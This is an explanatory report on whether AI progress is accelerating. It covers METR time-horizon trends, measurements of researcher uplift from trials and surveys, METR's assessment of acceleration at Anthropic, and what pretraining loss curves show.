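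On three of the measures, the pair of lines predicted best. Reasoning models started above the older line and improved two to three times as fast. A single smooth curve can't easily reproduce both a jump and a new slope. Epoch AI doesn't attribute the change to reasoning alone, because over the same few months companies began using much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers) and giving models more compute while they answer.

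WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Companies have not focused their training on such conditions, which may be why the faster progress on other measures didn't carry over. Epoch AI may also have missed an acceleration, because it had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models. But the three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so the acceleration may not extend to other kinds of tasks.

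This is good evidence that progress sped up after 2023 but weak evidence that it keeps speeding up, because the best description is two straight lines. Nobody could have drawn the second line in summer 2024, before the first reasoning models appeared. On each measure, several of the upward-bending curves predicted almost as well as the best one, so the data could not rule them out, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

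### Why the shapes look alike

Six months is too short to tell differently shaped growth curves apart. The table below shows three imaginary time horizons that all start at one hour and at first double about every four months. The first levels off at 1,000 hours, the second keeps doubling at the same pace, and in the third each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before.

| Time since start | S-shaped curve (hours) | Exponential curve (hours) | Shrinking doubling time (hours) |
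|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 1 year | 7.9 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 years | 60 | 64 | 124 |
| 3 years | 340 | 512 | 3,200 |
| 4 years | 800 | 4,100 | 240,000 |

After a year, the highest of the three curves is only 14% above the lowest, a small gap compared with the confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon, which spanned a factor of twelve. By the fourth year, the horizon is five months of human work on one curve and longer than a human life on another. The third curve becomes infinite after six years and eight months.

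The S-shaped curve grows at its full exponential rate multiplied by the share of the ceiling that remains. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is still 99% of the full rate, so you can't tell from the data that a ceiling exists. A hyperbola's growth rate rises over time. It equals one divided by the time left before the curve reaches infinity, so it hardly changes from one year to the next until that point is near.

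METR says it did not fit an S-shaped curve to its own chart because, with no slowdown yet, tiny differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. It did try a hyperbola on models released between 2019 and March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better. That was a fair test of whether progress had already begun to curve upward like a hyperbola, but it provides little evidence about a process that might begin once AI does much of the research.

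### How earlier forecasts have done

Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, is the best-known attempt to forecast AI from its inputs. It forecasts when "transformative" AI, with effects as large as those of the Industrial Revolution, will arrive. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, using quantities from biology as guides. These included the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, around 10^24 operations, and the computation of all nervous systems over the whole of evolution, around 10^41. She then projected how quickly algorithms would improve, chips would get cheaper and budgets would grow, and calculated when somebody could afford the training run. Her median estimate was about 2050, which she revised to about 2040 in 2022.

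It is too early to judge Cotra's predicted date, but one of the assumptions behind it looks wrong. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the required compute every two to three years. Halving every 2.5 years would reduce it 16-fold in a decade, while the 2.5-fold yearly gain of recent years would reduce it about 9,500-fold. The model's anchors also differ by a factor of 10^17, so its answer depends mostly on how much weight a forecaster gives each one. The model was useful mainly because it made people state their assumptions, so others could later find mistakes in them.

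Simple extrapolation has erred in both directions. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, and she wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. By November GPT-6 Astra could do tasks that take about a working week, or 40 hours, near the top of her range. Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated their trend to predict that AI would handle month-long tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 40 hours, a doubling time of 3.6 months would lead to month-long tasks in the middle of 2027. Even a return to seven-month doublings would lead to them in early 2028, before the predicted range begins.

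In 2025, by contrast, people had expected too much progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalls finding the arguments for very fast progress reasonably compelling. Those arguments implied that the 50% horizon might reach eight hours by August, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours.

The *AI 2027* scenario assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would be faster than the last, rather than extending METR's straight line. After tdo (2025) posted METR's results for GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*, a commenter pointed out that the model's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, while the scenario projected four hours for the end of 2025. Another commenter noted that the scenario required a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August, when the best model had about 75%. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, still fell short of the projected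 horizon, with an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, released a new model in December 2025 that forecast the full automation of coding several years later than the original had. In the new model, AI that automates only part of the research speeds it up less. During 2026 the forecasters moved their dates earlier again, and Naam notes that their recent updates still project a singularity fairly soon. In February, Thomas Kwa of METR published a simpler, eight-parameter version of their model, which predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

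On another measure, the scenario in *AI 2027* now looks too cautious. In November, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI stands for "recursive self-improvement") puts this several months ahead of the scenario. Progress can therefore lag behind a forecast on task length while running ahead of it on the speed of research, so whether events have vindicated or refuted the scenario depends on which prediction is being judged.

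### What keeps a line straight

A trend in AI progress lasts as long as its causes keep growing at the same rate. Extending METR's line therefore assumes that companies can go on adding compute, researchers and better methods as quickly as before. This is often a safe assumption for a year or two, since companies have already ordered the chips and started building the data centers. It is less safe over longer periods. For example, a budget of $1 billion that triples every year would exceed $2 trillion after seven years, which is more than almost any country's annual output.

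Some causes of a trend run out sooner. If reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a company's training compute, the company can increase it a hundredfold by moving compute from other kinds of training. After that, it can grow only as fast as total training compute. If the shift towards reinforcement learning produced the faster trend since 2024, the trend may return to its earlier slope even without any setbacks. People predicted such a slowdown for 2026, and METR's November figures don't show one yet.

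A trend can also steepen. Reasoning models caused this once, and another new method could cause it again. AI that speeds up AI research could cause it repeatedly. A forecaster who extends the current trend assumes either that AI's contribution to research will stay small or that the rising difficulty of research will cancel it out.

How far a trend can be extrapolated also depends on how long it has held. Time horizons doubled almost twelve times in the six years between GPT-2 and o3, so another doubling or two is a modest extrapolation. Going from a working week to a working year would take between five and six more doublings, about half as many as in that whole period. The trend of doubling every four months is less than three years old, and METR has hardly any tasks that take a working week or more for which the human completion time is more than a guess.

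## How much faster do AI researchers work with AI?

AI can accelerate its own progress only by speeding up the people who build it, or eventually by replacing them. The usual measure of this speedup is uplift, which is how many times as much work a person gets done with AI as without it. A researcher with an uplift of 2 does in one week what would otherwise take two. Nobody can observe the same researcher in the same week both with and without AI, so every estimate of uplift requires some way of working out what would have happened without it.

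### Randomised trials

The most reliable way to measure AI's effect on speed is to randomize who uses it and when. In the first half of 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do on their own projects, then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), an uplift of about 0.84. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

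The models of early 2025 are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones. The developers' mistake still matters because much of the other evidence on uplift is people's own estimates. METR knows of no other study that compared perceived and measured gains for the same people (METR, 2026).

Developers in the trial could hold back tasks, a weakness that later became much worse. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes withholding tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large, open-ended tasks, where AI might have helped more.

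METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). These results correspond to uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04, but both intervals include zero effect.

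METR thinks the true uplift was higher, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back tasks. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Suppose this developer had one such task and five four-hour tasks on which AI was no help. All six would take 40 hours without AI and 22 with it, an uplift of 1.8. If the developer left out the 20-hour task, the trial would find no uplift.

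METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, couldn't say how long a single task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and ones in which everyone does the same tasks.

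### What the companies count

AI companies have data on their own researchers that outsiders can't collect, although the published figures don't come from experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere the essay gives the baseline as 2021–2025, but output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, so any of those four years gives the same comparison.

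By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code, up from a few per cent before Anthropic released its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. This share doesn't measure speed, since the total amount of code could have stayed the same. The eightfold rise is more informative, but Favaro and Clark call it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

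OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. Before June, they ran for less total time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

The 3.1 figure measures agents' running time, which is an input to research, so it doesn't show an uplift of 3.1, or of 4.1 with the human included. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the count. But an agent can also do far more than a person in an hour, so the true uplift could be higher or lower than the figure. OpenAI found that people had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

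OpenAI's other figures relate more directly to research. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though the company also had much more compute than in 2025. Researchers posted fewer requests for technical help on one of the main internal channels, and a team that used to hold office hours for troubleshooting experiments stopped because agents had taken over much of that work. These changes would be hard to explain if agents weren't useful, but they don't show how much agents speed up research.

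### Asking the staff

Surveys usually give higher estimates of uplift than the trials do. Anthropic has published several survey results in its system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, highlighted by LessWrong contributor wunan, heavy users reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x.

| Who answered | AI in use | Reported uplift |
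|---|---|---|
| Heavy users at Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Median 2, mean above 3 |
| 16 Anthropic staff | Claude Opus 4.6 | Median 2, mean 2.5, range 1.3 to 8 |
| 130 Anthropic research staff | Claude Mythos Preview | Median 4 |
| 349 technical workers, surveyed by METR | Various, early 2026 | Median 1.4 to 2 in value, 3 in speed |

The answers depend a lot on whether the question is about speed or value. METR asked people how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was a factor of 3. It also asked three questions about the value of their work, such as how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to hire to replace them. The median answers to those questions ranged from 1.4 to 2.

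METR has reasons to think even the lower figures are too high. Seven respondents answered 10 or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and is confident that both exaggerated. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI.

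In the 2025 trial, the developers overestimated their uplift by a factor of roughly 1.4. Correcting for an error of the same size would reduce Anthropic's median of 4 to about 2.8, and METR's median of 2 to 1.4. Nobody knows whether people still make the same error with better tools and more practice. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat below 4. In February 2026, when the median in Anthropic's staff survey was 2, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in a podcast interview that coding models gave a total speed-up of 15–20%. He may have meant the company's overall progress, which can rise much less than one person's output.

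The weakness of staff surveys mattered that month for a risk report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little danger of Opus 4.6 automating research, because the model couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the argument depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

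In May METR criticized the survey as weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and Anthropic's framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", and with 16 people a single answer is 6% of the sample. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on its own tests and the lack of any public sign that the model was automating research. Among other changes, METR recommends also surveying managers, because they decide whether the tools are worth their cost.

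### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the research

People change what they work on when they get a faster tool, so "uplift" is ambiguous. METR (2026) distinguishes three kinds. Uplift on old tasks is the time saved on the work a person did before AI, and uplift on new tasks is the time saved on the work they choose to do now. Uplift in value is how much more their work is worth, and it normally lies between the other two.

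METR gives the example of an engineer who spends half of each day on documents and half on code. Before AI, a document took one hour and a code change took five. With AI, a code change also takes one hour. The engineer still divides the day equally, so the number of code changes rises fivefold and the number of documents stays the same. Counting only code would therefore give an uplift of 5. The tasks that filled an eight-hour day before AI now take 4.8 hours, an uplift of 1.67. The tasks that fill a day with AI would have taken 24 hours without it, an uplift of 3. If documents and code are equally important and each is worth little without the other, the uplift in value is the square root of 5, or 2.24.

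The gap can be much larger for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because they take little effort with AI. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But no one would have spent four years on the fixes, so they were presumably worth much less than four years of an engineer's time. A similar problem affects METR (2026), which estimated time savings from records of Claude Code sessions by seven of its own staff. The estimates ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold, and the researcher who did the analysis treats them as a loose upper limit on true uplift.

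Work that AI can't speed up also limits the total. Suppose a fifth of a project can't go any faster, and AI makes the other four-fifths s times as fast. A project that used to take one month now takes 0.2 + 0.8/s months, so:

total speed-up = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/s)

| Speed-up of four-fifths of the work | Total speed-up |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 4.6 |
| Unlimited | 5 |

The total speedup never exceeds five, however good the AI becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. In the third row, the fifth of the work that AI doesn't speed up already takes two-thirds of the remaining time. Favaro and Clark report that Anthropic has run into this problem because engineers can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

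The limit applies only while the slow fifth stays slow. That fifth could plausibly be choosing what to try next, and Anthropic has tested whether models are getting better at this. It took 129 moments when a researcher had made a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which had access to how the session ended, rated Opus 4.5's suggestion above the researcher's 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. Models are getting better at choosing the next step, but the test doesn't show that they can replace a researcher who is choosing well.

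### Kwa's calculation

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what Anthropic's eightfold rise in code implies about research. Kwa (2026) starts from a standard economic formula, in which research output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

If AI multiplies the amount of code by M and doesn't help with anything else, uplift is M^β, where β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

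This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. An elasticity of zero would mean that research needs the two in fixed proportions, and a large elasticity would mean that either can easily replace the other. Kwa repeated the calculation for other elasticities, assuming that researchers divide their time in the most productive way.

| Elasticity of substitution | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Implied share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
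|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

Uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects almost cancel out. If code is a poor substitute, researchers with a fast coding tool should code less and spend the time they save on other work. To produce eight times the code anyway, they would need an extremely fast tool, which must then be saving them a lot of time. If code is a good substitute, they should code nearly all day, and a much smaller speed-up is enough to explain the same output. The cancellation is partly luck, since it works best when code output rises by a factor of about 7.4, which is close to Anthropic's figure.

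Amdahl's law treats the proportions of coding and other work as fixed. If half of the work is not coding and can't go faster, research can at most double, and there would be no reason to write more than twice as much code. Kwa infers from the eightfold rise in code that research doesn't need fixed proportions. A sceptic can instead conclude that the proportions are fairly rigid and that Anthropic's engineers are writing a lot of code that adds little to research.

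Kwa thinks the eightfold rise in lines of code may overstate uplift. AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code, which would lower the uplift estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI also tends to use more lines for the same job. In the 2025 trial, ten developers had tasks both with and without AI, and they added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the uplift estimate to between 1.84 and 2.08. People may also be writing more code because it has become fun.

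Kwa's colleague Nate Rush, whose comments he quotes, gives these objections more weight. Rush finds an uplift of 2 plausible for a single researcher but thinks Kwa concludes too much from one metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold, for which Kwa's basic formula gives an uplift of about 1.6. Kwa replies that code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times and then 8 times in the next two quarters. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, so wordiness can't account for much of the later rise. This reply is weaker against the objection about low-value code, which people may write more of as it gets easier to produce.

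The assumption about coding time matters as much as any of this. Kwa sets β at a half because that was roughly the median answer among people he asked. If researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, the basic formula gives an uplift of exactly 2, and if they spent a quarter, 1.7. Anthropic's average also covers everyone who contributes code, including people who build products, and Kwa accepts that research uplift would be lower if the gains were mostly in jobs outside research. His estimate could also be too low, because he assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, his basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

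Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. Given the surveys, his calculation and Rush's objections, an uplift between about 1.5 and 3 is reasonable for Anthropic in spring 2026. The trials can't narrow this range. The uplift has probably risen since then, because the models have improved and agent use has increased.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

An uplift in this range is good evidence for part of the argument's first link, that AI can do AI research. An uplift close to 1 in 2026 would have seriously undermined the case for an explosion soon. Agents now write most of Anthropic's code, and at OpenAI they also monitor training runs and fix broken experiments. But people still set the direction. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. Anthropic announced in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work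 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), which leaves people leading most of it.

Uplift can't show that progress sustains its own acceleration, because it only compares work with and without AI at a single time. Even if progress sped up as much as researchers did, a constant uplift of 3 would shorten a doubling time of nine months to three months and then keep it there. Actual progress would speed up less, because experiments also need compute. Using a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, Kwa calculates that an uplift of 2.83 makes research and development as a whole only 1.77 times as fast.

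Acceleration would be self-sustaining only if uplift kept rising while staff and compute stayed constant. The amount of code Anthropic produced per person more than tripled between the end of 2025 and the middle of 2026. But AI companies' compute has been tripling every year, according to Kwa, so some of the improvement in the models that write the code came from extra chips. To find out how much came from AI's own work, researchers have to measure how fast the models improve and then separate the causes, as METR attempted in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

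## Has AI progress sped up, and is AI the cause?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To meet it, capabilities must advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automated research caused the speedup, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company has already crossed it.

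Showing that AI progress has sped up takes different evidence from showing that AI is the cause. Measurements can show that the pace has risen, but the increase could come from AI, new staff, a larger model or a research idea that was slow to produce results.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment, published on November 5, is the most direct public evidence on both questions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time workers spent August 12 to October 29 at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted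 access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence that AI progress has sped up comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress on the index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

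That interval covers only the noise in METR's preferred analysis. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, a year would bring only about five extra weeks of progress, which hardly anyone would notice. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests this figure is lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes recent scores less precise.

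Anthropic's own estimates are close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These estimates agree well, but they don't independently confirm each other because they come from the same company's data.

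Some people who follow AI closely expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

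The public therefore has to treat METR's conclusion partly as expert testimony. METR has a good record of publishing results that AI companies and enthusiasts don't like, including the trial in which AI slowed developers down. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

### A bigger model or a faster pace

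A sceptic can accept all of Anthropic's scores and still deny that the pace has changed. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first of a class of models larger than its Opus models. Moving to a larger class could bring a one-off gain, after which progress would continue at the old rate. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year, and a larger model adds 8 points at once. The index then rises by 23 points that year, about 1.5 times the usual amount, and a straight line fitted to that year will show an acceleration. The year after, the index rises by 15 points again.

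The estimate can also depend heavily on where an analyst starts the new trend. In April, Anthropic calculated that its index was rising 1.86 times as fast as before if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6. The second figure is so high because the later start left little in the new trend besides the jump to Mythos Preview.

METR's answer relies on unreleased models. Mowshowitz agrees that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. The unreleased models don't fit this pattern because they keep improving faster than the old trend after that jump. Including the most recent unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

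This rules out a jump alone, but a jump could still explain part of the rise. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and a new slope after it. This version fits the data quite well, with the new slope 1.63 times as steep as the old one. The ratio is 1.69 if the new slope starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to use it. An analysis can therefore account for the larger model class and still find a substantial acceleration. The good fit doesn't show that dprkay's version is right, though, because with so few models on the graph, an extra jump will almost always improve the fit. dprkay guesses that the speed-up was around 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently.

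METR also says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This would be strong evidence against the larger-model explanation if Mythos had needed far more compute than the usual trend allowed. But dprkay points out that Mythos Preview may have been on the compute trend while the smaller Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were below it, in which case size could still explain why Mythos was so much better than they were. METR's claim is also only about compute for training runs, so it doesn't by itself rule out that more compute for experiments contributed.

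### How much AI contributed at Anthropic

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled, that share means AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast as before. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons, so this figure is much harder to assess than the speed-up.

AI could speed up AI progress without doing research on its own, by helping people work faster. Most of any speedup would have to come from this help, because METR found that AI could not yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

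The timing makes it harder to explain the acceleration by AI alone. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration when it began in late 2025. In April, after interviewing the people responsible, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research. On METR's account, something else helped to raise the pace, and AI later became the main reason it stayed high. This is possible, since the models were improving quickly and Anthropic's staff were using them more. But the other factors would have had to fade as AI's contribution grew, without an obvious change in the overall trend.

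A comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's assessment offers a simpler explanation than AI assistance. The best ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, but the pace of Anthropic's models didn't double until late 2025. The commenter, nostalgebraist, suggests that Anthropic may have gotten the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. The best models in the industry are not improving four times as fast as before 2024, as would be expected if AI assistance had doubled the pace a second time.

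This account would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers. OpenAI's earlier acceleration came mostly during METR's baseline period, so it makes the old trend steeper and the recent change smaller. But the evidence for the account is thin. nostalgebraist describes the public data as sparse and noisy, and METR made its guess after seeing internal figures on reinforcement learning. If the cause is a delayed gain from reinforcement learning, Anthropic's pace should stay at its new level or perhaps fall back, whereas a growing contribution from AI would push it higher.

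Hiring is another possible cause. Two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned it, and one of them considered it the most important factor. Another researcher's "favored interpretation" was a non-AI factor, which Anthropic redacted. Eleven quotations can't settle the cause, but they show that even people with inside information disagree about it.

### What pretraining loss measures

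Benchmarks saturate, and companies can train for them. Pretraining loss avoids both problems to some extent. In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. Its loss is low if it usually gave the correct token a high probability. For a single token with probability p, the loss is:

loss = −ln p

The model's overall loss is its average loss over all the tokens in a test text it hasn't seen. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. A model that predicted every token perfectly would have a loss of zero, but no model can reach this on real text because people's next words aren't completely predictable.

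*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November, gives OpenAI's record of this measure. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, writes that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from training it to predict text well, and that other techniques then put that intelligence to use. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code. The main values are from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the right-hand column converts them into the typical probability of the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

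| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The differences look small, but small gains per token add up over a long argument or program.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the record of 13 models, leaving out an unreleased one. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Over the nine months to November, the newer line falls by about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. By AI Impacts' measure, this puts OpenAI about four and a half years ahead of its earlier trend, less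 than the ten years that count as a discontinuity. The change is still surprising, because each doubling of compute normally reduces loss by less than the one before.

The old rate is a poor baseline, though, because loss did not fall steadily before 2026. It fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, slightly more than the fitted line falls between 2022 and February 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The "seven times" figure therefore comes from comparing the recent fall with a mostly flat period. The recent fall looks much less unusual when compared with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

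The units may also have changed. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the record may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer covers the same text in 10% fewer tokens, an equally good model's loss per token rises by 11%, from 0.91 to 1.01. That could have hidden real progress in 2024 and made the early line too flat. It couldn't have produced the turn in 2026, because OpenAI had by then been using the newer tokenizer for well over a year. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the test text is small.

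### Loss and capability can part ways

Even a perfectly measured fall in loss wouldn't show that models were gaining capability seven times as fast. OpenAI's models improved a great deal between 2023 and 2025 while their loss hardly changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining.

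In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress comes from outside pretraining. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, ECI scores at a given loss still rose over time, at 52% of the rate for the best such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Roughly half of the progress would therefore have continued if loss had stopped falling. The result held whether loss was measured on code, web pages or a mixture, but it may not apply to the leading companies' closed models.

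In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend, while the ECI and a second capability index, the MCI, did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis that METR proposed on December 5 to explain the difference. Under this hypothesis, models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they write while working on a problem, so capability scores may not closely follow the quality of the underlying model. If the hypothesis is wrong, the simplest alternative is that the fall in loss has mattered less for ability than one would expect from the graph.

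Anthropic released its own loss curve on December 4. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows loss falling over time for both companies. This alone is not a sign of acceleration, because loss also falls when a company simply adds compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he was replying to Pachocki's proposal that companies agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they can monitor their models better, and he thinks such a limit has drawbacks. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so a limit would encourage companies to rely on that stage more. They could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit was lifted.

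The slope of a loss curve therefore doesn't show whether AI progress has paused or exploded. Loss is most useful alongside capability scores and figures on training compute.

### Why OpenAI's loss might have fallen

The LessWrong contributor gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that ordinary human work could explain the change in OpenAI's loss. For about two years, OpenAI was widely reported to have trouble scaling up its pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its training problems, applied the improvements that had accumulated, and used compute that it previously couldn't use well. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, enough for a large training run of three or four months. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what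 happened, but considers it the default explanation that any other has to beat.

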